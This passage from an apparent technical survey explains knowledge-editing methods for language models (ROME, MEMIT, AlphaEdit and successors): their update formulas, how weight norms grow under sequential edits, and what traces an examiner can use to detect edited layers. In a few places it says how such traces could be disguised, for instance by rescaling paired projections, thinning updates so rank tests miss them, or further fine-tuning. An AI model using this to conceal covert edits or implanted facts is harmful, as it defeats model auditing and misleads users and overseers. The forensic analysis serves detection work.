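$$\Delta W = R\,(K^\top C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top C^{-1}$$

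For a single fact, this formula is the same as ROME's. It differs from the second form of MEMIT's formula only in lacking the identity matrix I inside the brackets. Both updates therefore have the same bound on their rank, and their rows are mixtures of the same vectors.

The N-by-N matrix KᵀC⁻¹K has an inverse only if the edited keys are linearly independent. A batch of 10,000 facts, the largest Gupta and colleagues used, can't meet this condition on GPT-2 XL, where keys have only 6,400 components. Even in smaller batches, the matrix was often so close to singular that inverting it caused large numerical errors. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by adding α = 0.1 to each diagonal entry, so the constraint no longer holds exactly.

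With this fix, EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically when editing a single layer, though MEMIT was slightly better on Llama 2. The two methods also did similar damage to Llama 2's performance on four general language tasks. Gupta and colleagues had hoped that EMMET's exact constraint would reduce this damage. They suggest it didn't help because each key is an average over several contexts, so matching its target exactly has little value.

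The similar results may have a simpler explanation, because the stabilised EMMET update is exactly MEMIT's formula with C replaced by αC. For the same C, EMMET with α = 0.1 is therefore MEMIT with a tenth of the weight on old keys. This would also explain why EMMET needed a larger preservation weight than MEMIT to reach the same peak score. If the constraint were exact, the weight would cancel out. The similar results are therefore weak evidence about whether an exact constraint helps.

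EMMET can use MEMIT's procedure to spread edits over several layers, but its single-layer experiments edit layer 17 of GPT-2 XL and layer 5 of GPT-J and Llama 2. Users often copy these layer choices to new models. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) applies EMMET to layer 5 of Llama 3 and Mistral because these models resemble Llama 2.

### PMET changes the targets and the shares

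MEMIT's target is a complete hidden state, which includes contributions from attention and earlier layers. In *PMET*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that a feed-forward matrix shouldn't have to reproduce all of this. PMET adds one adjustable vector to the attention output at layer L and another to the feed-forward output, and optimises them jointly. It then discards the attention vector and uses only the feed-forward output as the target value. PMET uses the same formula for ΔW as MEMIT, and the same default layers for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

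PMET also divides the remaining change by the square root of L − l + 1. In GPT-J, the first edited layer receives 1/√6, or 41%, of the change, compared with 17% under MEMIT. If every layer produced its full share and PMET recomputed the remainder as MEMIT does, the six layers would supply about 41, 26, 16, 9, 5 and 2% of the total. Larger weight differences in the lower edited layers might therefore suggest PMET, but this would be weak evidence because the size of ΔW also depends on the keys and on C.

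After 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, PMET had an overall score of 86.2 and MEMIT 85.8. PMET generalized better (92.8 against 88.6) but was less specific (71.4 against 73.7). When Li and colleagues spread PMET's update evenly over the layers, generalization fell to 78.4 and specificity rose to 77.3. Leaving out the attention vector had a smaller effect, lowering the overall score to 85.0. They also tried editing the attention weights, which slightly improved generalization but lowered specificity to 68.6, so the final method does not change those weights.

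These experiments don't show that PMET outperforms MEMIT because of its more precise target. Li and colleagues didn't test MEMIT with the square-root spread, and they set λ to 6,000 for PMET but 15,000 for MEMIT. A lower λ is known to favour generalization over specificity, which matches the difference they found between the two methods.

### MEND and MALMEN learn to transform gradients

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes MEND as a hypernetwork, a small neural network that outputs a change to another network's weights. Its input comes from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use to teach the model the new answer. MEND doesn't use the key covariance or search for the layer that holds a fact.

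Consider a weight matrix W that receives an input u at one token and returns y = Wu. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, then entry (i, j) of the gradient with respect to W is δᵢuⱼ. The whole gradient is a column times a row, δuᵀ, and so has rank one. A text with T tokens uses the same matrix T times, and its gradient is the sum

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t u_t^\top$$

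The gradient's rank is at most T, however large the matrix is. Each token contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient, though *PropMEND* (2025), which extends MEND, describes the gradient itself as rank-one. In the last layer of a GPT-style model, the rank of the gradient can't exceed the number of tokens in the answer, because the output at any other token doesn't affect the loss.

A network that mapped one full gradient to another would need far too many parameters. MEND instead takes the two vectors u and δ for each token and returns two new vectors of the same sizes, ũ and δ̃. The edit is

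$$\Delta W = -\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde\delta_t\tilde u_t^\top$$

where α is a step size that MEND learns for each layer. This update also has rank at most T. To train the hypernetwork, Mitchell and colleagues apply its edit to the model and then test a rephrased question and an unrelated input. The training rewards the correct answer to the first and unchanged predictions for the second. By default, MEND edits both feed-forward matrices in each of the last three layers of GPT-style models. In GPT-J these are layers 25 to 27, far from the ones that MEMIT edits.

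For a batch, MEND computes each edit separately and adds the results. On the 139-million-parameter BART-base, edit success fell from 98% for one fact to 67% for 125 facts. In the MEMIT paper's test of 10,000 edits on GPT-J, MEND took 98 seconds, but its efficacy was 15.7%, compared with 15.2% for the unedited model.

MALMEN, introduced in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023), still uses a hypernetwork but combines the edits by solving a least-squares problem, much as MEMIT does. It also separates the hypernetwork's computation from the language model's, which saves enough memory to edit thousands of facts at once, according to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023). Tan and colleagues tested it with up to 16,384 edits on GPT-J and T5-XL. A batch that large has more tokens than GPT-J's matrices have rows, so the weight difference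 need not have low rank.

A single plain gradient step on a short sentence also produces a low-rank update, so low rank isn't unique to locate-then-edit methods. Longer fine-tuning usually doesn't produce one, partly because common optimisers rescale each weight separately.

### Footprints of the five editors

The table lists the default settings from each editor's own paper, for one edit with ROME and one batch of N facts with the others. An update's rank can't exceed the smaller dimension of the matrix. The layer numbers come from the papers, which don't always agree. For example, Gupta and colleagues put ROME's edit to GPT-2 XL at layer 17, while the ROME paper puts it at layer 18.

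| Editor | Matrices changed | Rank per matrix | What the row space encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One down-projection (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL) | 1 | The subject's key, multiplied by C⁻¹ |
| MEMIT | Down-projections in several layers (3–8 in GPT-J, 6–10 in GPT-NeoX) | At most N | The N subjects' keys at that layer, multiplied by C⁻¹ |
| EMMET | One down-projection (layer 17 in GPT-2 XL, 5 in GPT-J and Llama 2), or several with MEMIT's spread | At most N | As for MEMIT |
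| PMET | Down-projections in several layers (3–8 in GPT-J, 6–10 in GPT-NeoX) | At most N | As for MEMIT |
| MEND | Both feed-forward matrices in each of the last three layers of GPT-style models | At most the number of tokens in the batch | The inputs at those tokens, as transformed by the hypernetwork |

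## How weights grow and distort after many edits

Keeping a model up to date by editing it usually takes more than one batch of edits. In sequential editing, each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. With ROME or MEMIT, the model eventually breaks, sometimes within a hundred edits and sometimes after more than a thousand, and the norms of the edited matrices usually grow much larger before it does. An examiner can look for this growth without the original model by comparing a matrix's norm with those of its counterparts in neighbouring layers.

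### How rank-one updates add up

Suppose an editor makes N rank-one updates, each of strength s. Write the i-th as s aᵢbᵢᵀ, where aᵢ and bᵢ have length 1. The squared Frobenius norm of their sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\,a_i b_i^\top\Big\|_F^2 = s^2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(a_i\cdot a_j)(b_i\cdot b_j)$$

If the columns aᵢ are mutually orthogonal and so are the rows bᵢ, only the N terms with i = j remain in the squared Frobenius norm, so the Frobenius norm is s√N. The sum is a singular value decomposition with N equal singular values, so its spectral norm is s. If all the updates point in the same direction, they add up to Ns abᵀ, and both norms are Ns.

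The sum of 1,000 orthogonal updates of strength 1 has a Frobenius norm of 31.6 and a spectral norm of 1, while both norms are 1,000 if the updates are aligned. In an intermediate case, the updates have orthogonal row vectors but identical column vectors, roughly as if someone gave a thousand different subjects the same new object. Both norms are then 31.6, and the sum has rank one even though it combines a thousand edits.

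Even slight alignment between updates makes the norm of their sum much larger. If the product (aᵢ·aⱼ)(bᵢ·bⱼ) averages only 0.01 over all pairs of different updates, the squared norm is 1,000 + 999,000 × 0.01 = 10,990. The Frobenius norm is then 105, more than three times the orthogonal value.

### How much real matrices grow

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time and tracked how far the edited layers moved from their original weights. The distance grew slowly and then jumped, at which point the model lost almost all its earlier edits. This happened after 100 to 1,000 edits with ROME, depending on the sample, and after about 1,400 with MEMIT on GPT-J.

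ROME's jumps came from single edits that disabled the model even when the researchers applied them first. These edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did, probably because of the faulty denominator in ROME's original code. In MEMIT's case, the edit that broke the model did no such damage when applied first, so the earlier edits must have made the collapse possible.

In a later study, *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits in batches of 100. In Llama 3 8B, they edited layers 4 to 8. MEMIT increased the norms of the edited matrices more than tenfold, and AlphaEdit, an editor designed to protect existing knowledge, doubled them. The norms of the matrices in the other layers did not change.

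A layer with larger weights contributes a larger share of the final hidden state. In the unedited model, the feed-forward output of layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the total norm of all such contributions. After the 10,000 edits, it accounted for 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and the five layers MEMIT edited together accounted for 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". They think it helps edits succeed because the edited layers outweigh the others, and damages the model's general abilities for the same reason.

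Two other papers give figures for Llama 2 7B. *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) reports the norm of the edited matrix. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest singular value of the sum of all updates.

| Edits | Norm of edited matrix: ROME | Norm of edited matrix: MEMIT | Largest singular value of summed updates: ROME | Same: MEMIT | Same: MEND |
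|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117.05 | 116.57 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 117.12 | 116.59 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 118.28 | 116.91 | 7.25 | 7.46 | 14.08 |
| 50 | 142.63 | 118.26 | 11.38 | 15.63 | 75.53 |
| 100 | 269.49 | 121.68 | 15.62 | 23.39 | 127.89 |
| 200 | – | – | 57.61 | 935 | 191.04 |
| 500 | – | 6,307.3 | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | – | 9,291.1 | – | – | – |

Between 10 and 100 edits, MEND's largest singular value rises ninefold, which is close to what aligned updates would produce. ROME's only doubles and MEMIT's triples, so their updates overlap much less.

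Alignment can't explain the growth over MEMIT's second hundred updates. The first hundred updates have a combined spectral norm of 23, and all two hundred have 935. The second hundred must therefore have a combined spectral norm of at least 912, about forty times that of the first hundred, so the individual updates must have become larger.

### Why later updates are larger

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain this with a feedback loop. They simplify ROME's formula by replacing the key covariance C with the identity, so that the update is (v\* − Wk)kᵀ/‖k‖². Expanding the squared norm of W + ΔW then gives

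$$\|W'\|_F^2 = \|W\|_F^2 + \frac{\|v^*\|^2 - \|Wk\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In Llama 3 and GPT-J, both old and new values lengthened as the matrix grew, but the new values lengthened faster. The squared norm therefore grew exponentially, by a roughly constant factor per edit. If each edit increased the squared norm by 1%, for example, 1,000 edits would multiply it by about 21,000 and the norm by about 145. Consistent with exponential growth, the norms measured under MEMIT followed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. However, these experiments also used the identity in place of C, so the norm may grow at a different rate under standard MEMIT.

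Liu and colleagues' remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, rescales each v\* to the typical length of new values in the unedited model. If the matrix becomes too large, Wk becomes longer than v\* and the next edit shrinks the matrix. They tested this on streams of 20,877 CounterFact edits and 19,086 zsRE edits, made one at a time. On Llama 3, the final model gave the new answer for 98.0% of the CounterFact edits and 93.2% of the zsRE edits. Plain MEMIT scored 1.0% on zsRE and 51.0% on CounterFact, where a broken model scores about 50% because the test compares only two answers.

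### The condition number and PRUNE

An earlier explanation focuses on the condition number, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. The edit in the first toy example raised the condition number from 1 to 3.

Ma and colleagues represent a stored association as Wk = v and ask how much the key k would have to change to still return v after an edit. They show that the upper bound on this relative change rises with the condition number. In Llama 2, sequential edits raised the largest singular value while the smallest barely changed, so the condition number rose. They conclude that each new edit can disturb old knowledge more than the last.

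But when the model runs, the key for an unrelated fact stays the same, at least at the lowest edited layer, and its value changes by ΔWk. This change depends on how much of the key lies in the row space of the update, which the condition number doesn't measure. The theorem also bounds only the worst case. A rising condition number is good evidence that a few directions have become too strong, but it doesn't identify which facts the model will lose.

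Their method, PRUNE, weakens those directions in the sum of the updates. It leaves the original matrix alone, because trimming the edited matrix directly would damage the original knowledge too. If σ_max is the largest singular value of the original matrix, PRUNE replaces every singular value σ̂ of the summed updates that exceeds σ_max with

$$\bar\sigma = \sigma_{\max} + \log_\alpha\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

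where α controls the strength of the trimming. If σ_max were 20 and α were 2, a singular value of 935 would become 25.5. Smaller singular values stay as they are. Because none becomes zero, the trimmed sum keeps its rank and row space, and an examiner with both checkpoints can still study them.

Ma and colleagues argue that the largest singular values mostly contain redundant information. Their example is making the same edit N times, which would multiply its singular value by N. With a real editor, repeating the edit would add little, because the matrix already returns the required value after the first one. Trimming the singular values with PRUNE did help at first. After 100 zsRE edits with MEMIT, Llama 2's performance on general tasks fell nearly to zero without PRUNE but stayed close to the unedited model's with it. PRUNE performed poorly on the much longer sequences of edits that Liu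 and colleagues used to test Norm-Anchor Scaling, scoring 49.9% on CounterFact and zero on zsRE with Llama 3.

### How ENCORE limits the norm

ENCORE, the editor that Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes large changes costly from the start. It adds the term λₙ‖W′ − W‖²_F to MEMIT's objective. The solution keeps its closed form:

$$\Delta W = RK^\top(C + KK^\top + \lambda_n I)^{-1}$$

Here C already includes MEMIT's weight on old keys. Adding λₙI has the most effect in directions that ordinary keys rarely use, where C is small and MEMIT can otherwise make large changes with little penalty.

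The earlier two-by-two example shows the effect. There, C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the key was (1, 1) and the required change was (2, −1). MEMIT's update has a Frobenius norm of 1.02 and makes 56% of the change. With λₙ = 1, the norm falls to 0.71, but the update makes only 41% of the change. The update still has rank one, but its row factor is now proportional to kᵀ(C + λₙI)⁻¹, so an examiner who multiplies by C alone will not recover the key's direction exactly.

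ENCORE also ends the search for the new value earlier, soon after the new object becomes the most probable word in every context used for the search. Unedited Llama 3 assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it knew, but after MEMIT edits it assigned an average of 0.77 to the new facts. Stopping early lowered the average for new facts to 0.41 and cut the editing time by 61%.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits on Llama 3, MEMIT's overall score was 50.1. Early stopping alone raised it to 57.2, the norm penalty alone to 71.9, and both together to 73.7. On GPT-2 XL the gain was negligible, from 74.2 to 74.6, and adding the penalty to EMMET made its results slightly worse. Gupta and colleagues report that ENCORE preserved the models' performance on six general tasks, but they used only 100 examples per task, so they could easily have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

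Other recent editors seem to avoid runaway growth by normalising their inputs. Ma, Chen and colleagues (*More Edits, More Stable*, 2026) studied two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit. Both keep a running mean and standard deviation of keys and gradients over all edits so far, and use them to standardise the vectors for each new batch. In a test of 20,000 edits on Llama 3, made in 200 steps, removing this normalisation made performance collapse. With normalisation, the second half of the edits worked better when made after the first half than when made on their own.

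The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the updates approach orthogonality and their norms stay below a fixed limit. If 200 updates were exactly orthogonal and each had norm s, their sum would have a norm of only about 14s. One assumption is that the distribution of gradients changes more slowly as editing continues. Ma and colleagues could check this only indirectly, by observing that their running estimates stabilized.

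### Sparsity, rank and shift in the accumulated change

Li and Chu describe the updates in continuous editing as sparse, low-rank and shifted from the original weight distribution. The shift is obvious after 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2, which raised the largest entry in the edited matrix from 0.70 to 199.8.

"Sparse" here means that most of an update is redundant. Keeping only 20% of the entries in a MEMIT update, chosen by size or at random, did not hurt performance in tests with 500 facts on Llama 2 and GPT-J. But dropping entries from a low-rank update can raise its rank. For example, the two-by-two matrix of ones has rank one, but setting one corner to zero makes it rank two. An examiner who relies on rank could therefore miss an update that has been thinned this way.

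Li and Chu's editor, AdaEdit, thins its updates differently. It takes the SVD of an update, keeps the components with the largest singular values, sets small entries in their singular vectors to zero and multiplies the factors back together. The resulting update can be sparse, and its rank can't exceed the number of components kept.

Li and Chu report a low rank for each batch of edits, but the accumulated change can have a higher rank. The down-projection in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 rows, so 41 batches of 100 facts could produce a difference of full rank.

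### One batch or many small edits

A batch editor fits all N facts together, while a sequential editor fits only the newest one. The basic formulas protect ordinary text but not earlier edits. Suppose a matrix has a single row, (0, 0), and C is the identity. ROME first maps the key (1, 0) to 1, which changes the row to (1, 0). It then maps the key (0.6, 0.8) to −1. The current output for that key is 0.6, so ROME subtracts 1.6 times the key from the row, which becomes (0.04, −1.28). The second fact is now right, but the first key returns 0.04 instead of 1. Solving for both facts at once gives the row (1, −2).

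The sequential edits lost a fact but produced smaller weights than the batch. Sequential editing alone cannot make the weights explode. If the keys and targets are fixed and some matrix satisfies them all, each correct ROME update is a projection, which never moves the matrix further from the batch solution. The total change, measured with the weighting in C, is therefore at most twice the batch's. The weights can explode only if the targets change, which happens because the editor searches for each new value in a model that earlier edits have distorted.

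Some editors reduce forgetting by adding the keys of earlier edits, K_p, to the formula:

$$\Delta W = RK^\top(C + K_pK_p^\top + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

With fixed keys and targets, repeating this update gives exactly the same matrix as one MEMIT batch. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined the extra term in *SpecEdit*. In GPT-2 XL, the spectrum of C fell slowly, while that of K_pK_pᵀ was concentrated in a few directions and had several sharp drops. The second drop came near the 500th eigenvalue after 500 edits and moved as the number of edits changed. This is largely expected, since N keys can span at most N directions. An examiner cannot use this spectrum to count edits from the weights alone, because computing it requires the keys of the edited subjects.

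Stripping the history term of the directions before the second drop lowered efficacy from 93.5% to 77.3%, while removing those after it had little effect. SpecEdit therefore keeps the strong directions of the history and removes the part of C that overlaps with them. After 2,000 facts were edited in batches of 100, this raised MEMIT's efficacy on Llama 3 from 65.7% to 99.4% on CounterFact. On GPT-2 XL, however, it lowered AlphaEdit's zsRE efficacy from 94.8% to 87.2%.

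Experiments suggest that the number of separate updates matters more than the number of facts. GPT-J still worked after MEMIT edited 10,000 facts in one batch, but in 2024 experiments by Gupta and colleagues, MEMIT broke the same model after about 1,400 edits made one at a time.

The row space doesn't show which procedure produced the edits. At the lowest edited layer, the keys don't change between updates, so both procedures build their rows from the same vectors, kᵀC⁻¹. The results differ mainly in the size of the change, and at higher layers, where the keys do shift between updates.

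### What an examiner can infer from an oversized layer

If a few adjacent down-projections are several times as large as those around them, and models of the same family show no such pattern, repeated editing is a plausible explanation. The affected layers also suggest where to look further, and perhaps which editor's default settings someone used. But you can't tell from the size which facts were edited, or even how many. MEMIT enlarged a Llama 2 matrix 54-fold with 500 edits, while 10,000 edits in batches enlarged the Llama 3 matrices a little over tenfold. One bad ROME edit or careless fine-tuning of a single matrix can also inflate a layer.

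The norm is also easy to disguise. Llama models multiply the activated vector by the output of a second, linear projection before the down-projection. Someone could divide the down-projection by ten and multiply that linear projection by ten without changing any output. An examiner should therefore compare both matrices with their counterparts in neighbouring layers.

A normal weight norm is weak evidence that a layer is unedited. ENCORE and Norm-Anchor Scaling limit norm growth over thousands of edits, and even ordinary MEMIT barely changes the norm after a few edits. When an update is orthogonal to the original matrix, their norms combine by the Pythagorean theorem, so an update with 2% of the original norm raises the total by only about 0.02%. Li and Chu measured roughly this increase after one MEMIT edit, from 116.57 to 116.59. Ten edits raised the norm by 0.3%, less than the 0.4% difference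 between the two unedited matrices in their table (117.05 for ROME and 116.57 for MEMIT).

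## Editors that protect existing knowledge and the traces they leave

MEMIT penalises damage to ordinary text but allows some if it improves the edit. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this trade-off in *AlphaEdit* by restricting each update to directions that ordinary keys barely use, which changes the row space of the weight difference. Another editor, RECT, computes a normal update and then deletes most of its entries, which changes the rank of the weight difference.

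### Building the projection

AlphaEdit starts from the key covariance C = K₀K₀ᵀ, which Fang and colleagues estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. An eigenvector of C is a direction u, of length 1, that C only rescales, so that Cu = cu. Its eigenvalue c shows how much ordinary keys use that direction, because

$$c = u^\top K_0K_0^\top u = \|K_0^\top u\|^2$$

If c is zero, no key in K₀ has any component along u. AlphaEdit collects the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix Û and forms the projection

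$$P = \hat U\hat U^\top$$

Multiplying a key by P keeps its components in these rare directions and removes everything else. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so P² = P. If all the chosen eigenvalues were zero, the chosen directions would lie in the null space of K₀, which consists of the directions in which the keys in K₀ have no component. PK₀ would then be zero, and adding any matrix of the form Δ̃P to W would leave the outputs for K₀ unchanged.

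In practice, the eigenvalues of C are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues keep every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01. The effect of this cut-off depends on the scale of C, since summing over 100,000 keys gives eigenvalues 100,000 times as large as averaging over them. To rebuild P, an examiner needs to know both the cut-off and how C was scaled.

### Solving for the update

AlphaEdit looks for the matrix Δ̃ that minimises

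$$\|(W+\tilde\Delta P)K - V\|_F^2 + \|\tilde\Delta P\|_F^2$$

The first term adds the new facts and the second keeps the update small. MEMIT's term for old keys is gone, because the projection is supposed to protect them. Write ΔW for Δ̃P and, as before, R for V − WK. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(\Delta W K - R)K^\top P + \Delta W = 0$$

Rearranging this gives

$$\Delta W = RK^\top P\,(KK^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

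As with MEMIT, an identity leads to a second form. Both (I + KᵀPK)KᵀP and KᵀP(KKᵀP + I) equal KᵀP + KᵀPKKᵀP, so

$$\Delta W = R\,(I + K^\top PK)^{-1}K^\top P$$

The second form also shows that the inverse always exists. KᵀPK equals (PK)ᵀ(PK), which has no negative eigenvalues, so adding the identity makes them all positive. Fang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by claiming that KKᵀP is positive semidefinite, but this isn't always true, because KKᵀP may not be symmetric.

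In the earlier two-by-two example, C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the key was (1, 1) and the required change was (2, −1). With a cut-off of 2, P keeps only the second component of the key, and

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{1+1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

This update makes 50% of the required change, compared with MEMIT's 56%, and doesn't affect the output for the common direction (1, 0). *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) warns that the projection can weaken an edit whose key lies largely in common directions. The paper simplifies AlphaEdit's update to MEMIT's update multiplied by P. In the example, that product would make only 44% of the required change, because its rows would still contain MEMIT's factor C⁻¹.

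For sequential editing, AlphaEdit adds the penalty ‖Δ̃PK_p‖², where K_p contains the keys of earlier edits. The update becomes

$$\Delta W = RK^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + KK^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

Projecting K_p does not appear to discard information needed to preserve earlier edits, although Liu and colleagues worry in *SpecEdit* that it could. Since ΔWK_p = ΔWPK_p, the discarded part of an old key has no effect on how much the new update changes that key's output.

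### What AlphaEdit leaves in the weight difference

AlphaEdit's updates differ from MEMIT's in their row space. The rows of an AlphaEdit update are combinations of the projected keys, kᵀP, instead of kᵀC⁻¹, and Sun and colleagues adjust their method of recovering subjects accordingly. In sequential use, the rows can also include projected keys from earlier edits. Location and rank don't distinguish the two methods, because AlphaEdit usually edits the same layers as MEMIT, including layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL, and the rank can't exceed the number of facts in either case.

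This suggests a test for an examiner who has the weight difference, although it is a deduction from the formulas that still needs checking on real edits. Take keys k from ordinary text, multiply them by ΔW, and compare the average squared result with the squared size of the update:

$$q = \frac{\text{average of } \|\Delta Wk\|^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,\|\Delta Wu_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|\Delta Wu_i\|^2}$$

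Here cᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the *average* of kkᵀ. The score q is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the update lies in each direction. An AlphaEdit update has no component in directions whose eigenvalues are above the cut-off, so its q can't exceed the cut-off when both are on the same scale. For comparison, the examiner can make a MEMIT edit to the same layer of the base model and compute its q. Dividing by the squared norm is equivalent to comparing updates of equal norm.

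AlphaEdit can score higher than MEMIT. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 0.25, the key is (1, 1, 1) and the cut-off is again 2. MEMIT's row points along (0.25, 1, 4), which gives q = 5.25/17.06 = 0.31. AlphaEdit's row points along (0, 1, 1), which gives q = 1.25/2 = 0.63. AlphaEdit's score is higher because it avoids the most common direction but weights the other two equally, whereas MEMIT gives the rarest direction by far the most weight. At equal norm, AlphaEdit would therefore disturb ordinary text more.

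A better version of the test multiplies ΔW only by the eigenvectors above the cut-off. The result should be zero for AlphaEdit, apart from rounding error, and small but nonzero for MEMIT. In the example, the common direction accounts for only 0.4% of the squared norm of MEMIT's update, so a little extra fine-tuning could easily hide the difference.

### The null space is only approximate

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured how much AlphaEdit disturbs ordinary outputs in practice. Its measure, knowledge leakage, is the norm of ΔWK₀, which is similar to q but doesn't correct for the size of the update. Across 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

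C usually has full rank, so its true null space contains only the zero vector. Keys from ordinary text still have small components along each direction below the cut-off, and the resulting errors add up over many edits. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the projection comes from a finite sample of keys. Even an exact null space of that sample wouldn't guarantee protection for other text.

The default projection also removes very few directions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions in Llama 3 8B's key space exceeded the cut-off, so P is almost the identity matrix. When they switched the projection off, efficacy, generalization and specificity hardly changed over most of the range of penalty weights they tested. The small number of removed directions does not by itself prove that the projection is unimportant, because ordinary keys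 use those directions most, and they could account for much of a key's length.

The weight on the size penalty ‖Δ̃P‖² mattered far more, and raising it from 0.00001 to 10 greatly improved all three scores. Lowering the cut-off so that P removed more directions improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization, presumably because the edits needed some of those directions. An AlphaEdit difference made with default settings therefore avoids a few very common directions but can otherwise lie almost anywhere.

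### How long the protection lasts

In its original tests, AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its specificity was 67.9%, higher than MEMIT's 51.6% but below the unedited model's 89.5%. AlphaEdit therefore still damaged many neighbouring facts, perhaps because the names of similar people and places share some of the rare directions it can change.

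Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000, efficacy had fallen to 48–49% on all four models they tested, about what a broken model scores on CounterFact. But at 10,000 edits it was 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3. Further editing is unlikely to repair a broken model, so something may have gone wrong with the measurements at 5,000. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is better evidence of a limit, since it fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

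The same study found that AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Even before editing, Phi-3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost the same probability in a test where one was correct, so its failure may be weak evidence about the projection. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null-space argument doesn't hold for Gemma 2 because the model normalises the feed-forward output before adding it to the hidden state. But normalising the matrix's output can't introduce a change if the update leaves that output unchanged. A more likely problem is that AlphaEdit computes its targets as if the matrix's output were added directly to the hidden state.

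Liu and colleagues used a harder test for BetaEdit, with one fact per update and success only if the new object became the top prediction. They gave all three editors in this table a penalty for disturbing earlier edits:

| Editor | GPT-J, 5,000 edits | GPT-J, 10,000 | Llama 3, 5,000 | Llama 3, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 74.5% | 27.2% | 87.1% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.9% | 82.6% | 0% | 0% |
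| BetaEdit | 96.6% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 73.2% |

AlphaEdit lasted longer than MEMIT on GPT-J but not on Llama 3, so its projection isn't reliably better than MEMIT's softer protection when both editors account for earlier edits.

### What the successors change

BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty on old keys but keeps the projection:

$$\Delta W = RK^\top P\,\big(\lambda_2 I + (KK^\top + K_pK_p^\top + \lambda_1K_0K_0^\top)P\big)^{-1}$$

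It also includes earlier edits when computing P, which it updates about every 1,000 edits. The penalty steers the update towards the rarest of the allowed directions, so the rows should look more like MEMIT's than AlphaEdit's do. With λ₁ at 0 or 10, efficacy and specificity on Llama 3 were close to zero after 5,000 edits. With λ₁ at 10,000, specificity was high but efficacy suffered.

Liu and colleagues also studied why protecting earlier edits helps preserve general abilities. They proved that protection reduces the Frobenius norm of the total change if no two updates point in opposing directions. This assumption is less plausible when someone repeatedly edits the same subject. In their measurements over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, the norm was smaller with protection, and the gap widened as edits accumulated.

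*EvoEdit* (2025) updates the projection P as editing proceeds to exclude the keys of all earlier edits, which keeps ‖PK_p‖ small by construction. The paper reports that this norm becomes several orders of magnitude larger in AlphaEdit, and calls this "null-space drift". Some of this growth is inevitable, because K_p gains a column with every edit while AlphaEdit's P stays the same.

If EvoEdit's projection were exact and the keys didn't shift, the rows of each new update would be orthogonal to those of all earlier ones. The updates' squared Frobenius norms and ranks would then both add up. The norm would grow without the extra amount that overlapping updates cause, and an examiner could count the edited directions until the matrix reached full rank.

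FisherEdit breaks the link between rank and the number of facts. It drops the projection and penalises changes to individual weights according to their Fisher information, which estimates how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions. Yang and colleagues estimate this from squared gradients on 1,000 exam questions. Let fᵢ be the scores for row i of the matrix and Dᵢ the diagonal matrix that contains them. For a single fact with residual r and no earlier edits, row i of the update is

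$$\Delta W_i = \frac{r_i\,k^\top D_i^{-1}}{\lambda + k^\top D_i^{-1}k}$$

ROME uses the same C for every row, so all its rows are parallel. FisherEdit weights each row differently. With k = (1, 1), r = (2, −1), λ = 0.5 and scores of (1, 2) for the first row and (2, 1) for the second, the update is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\-0.25&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

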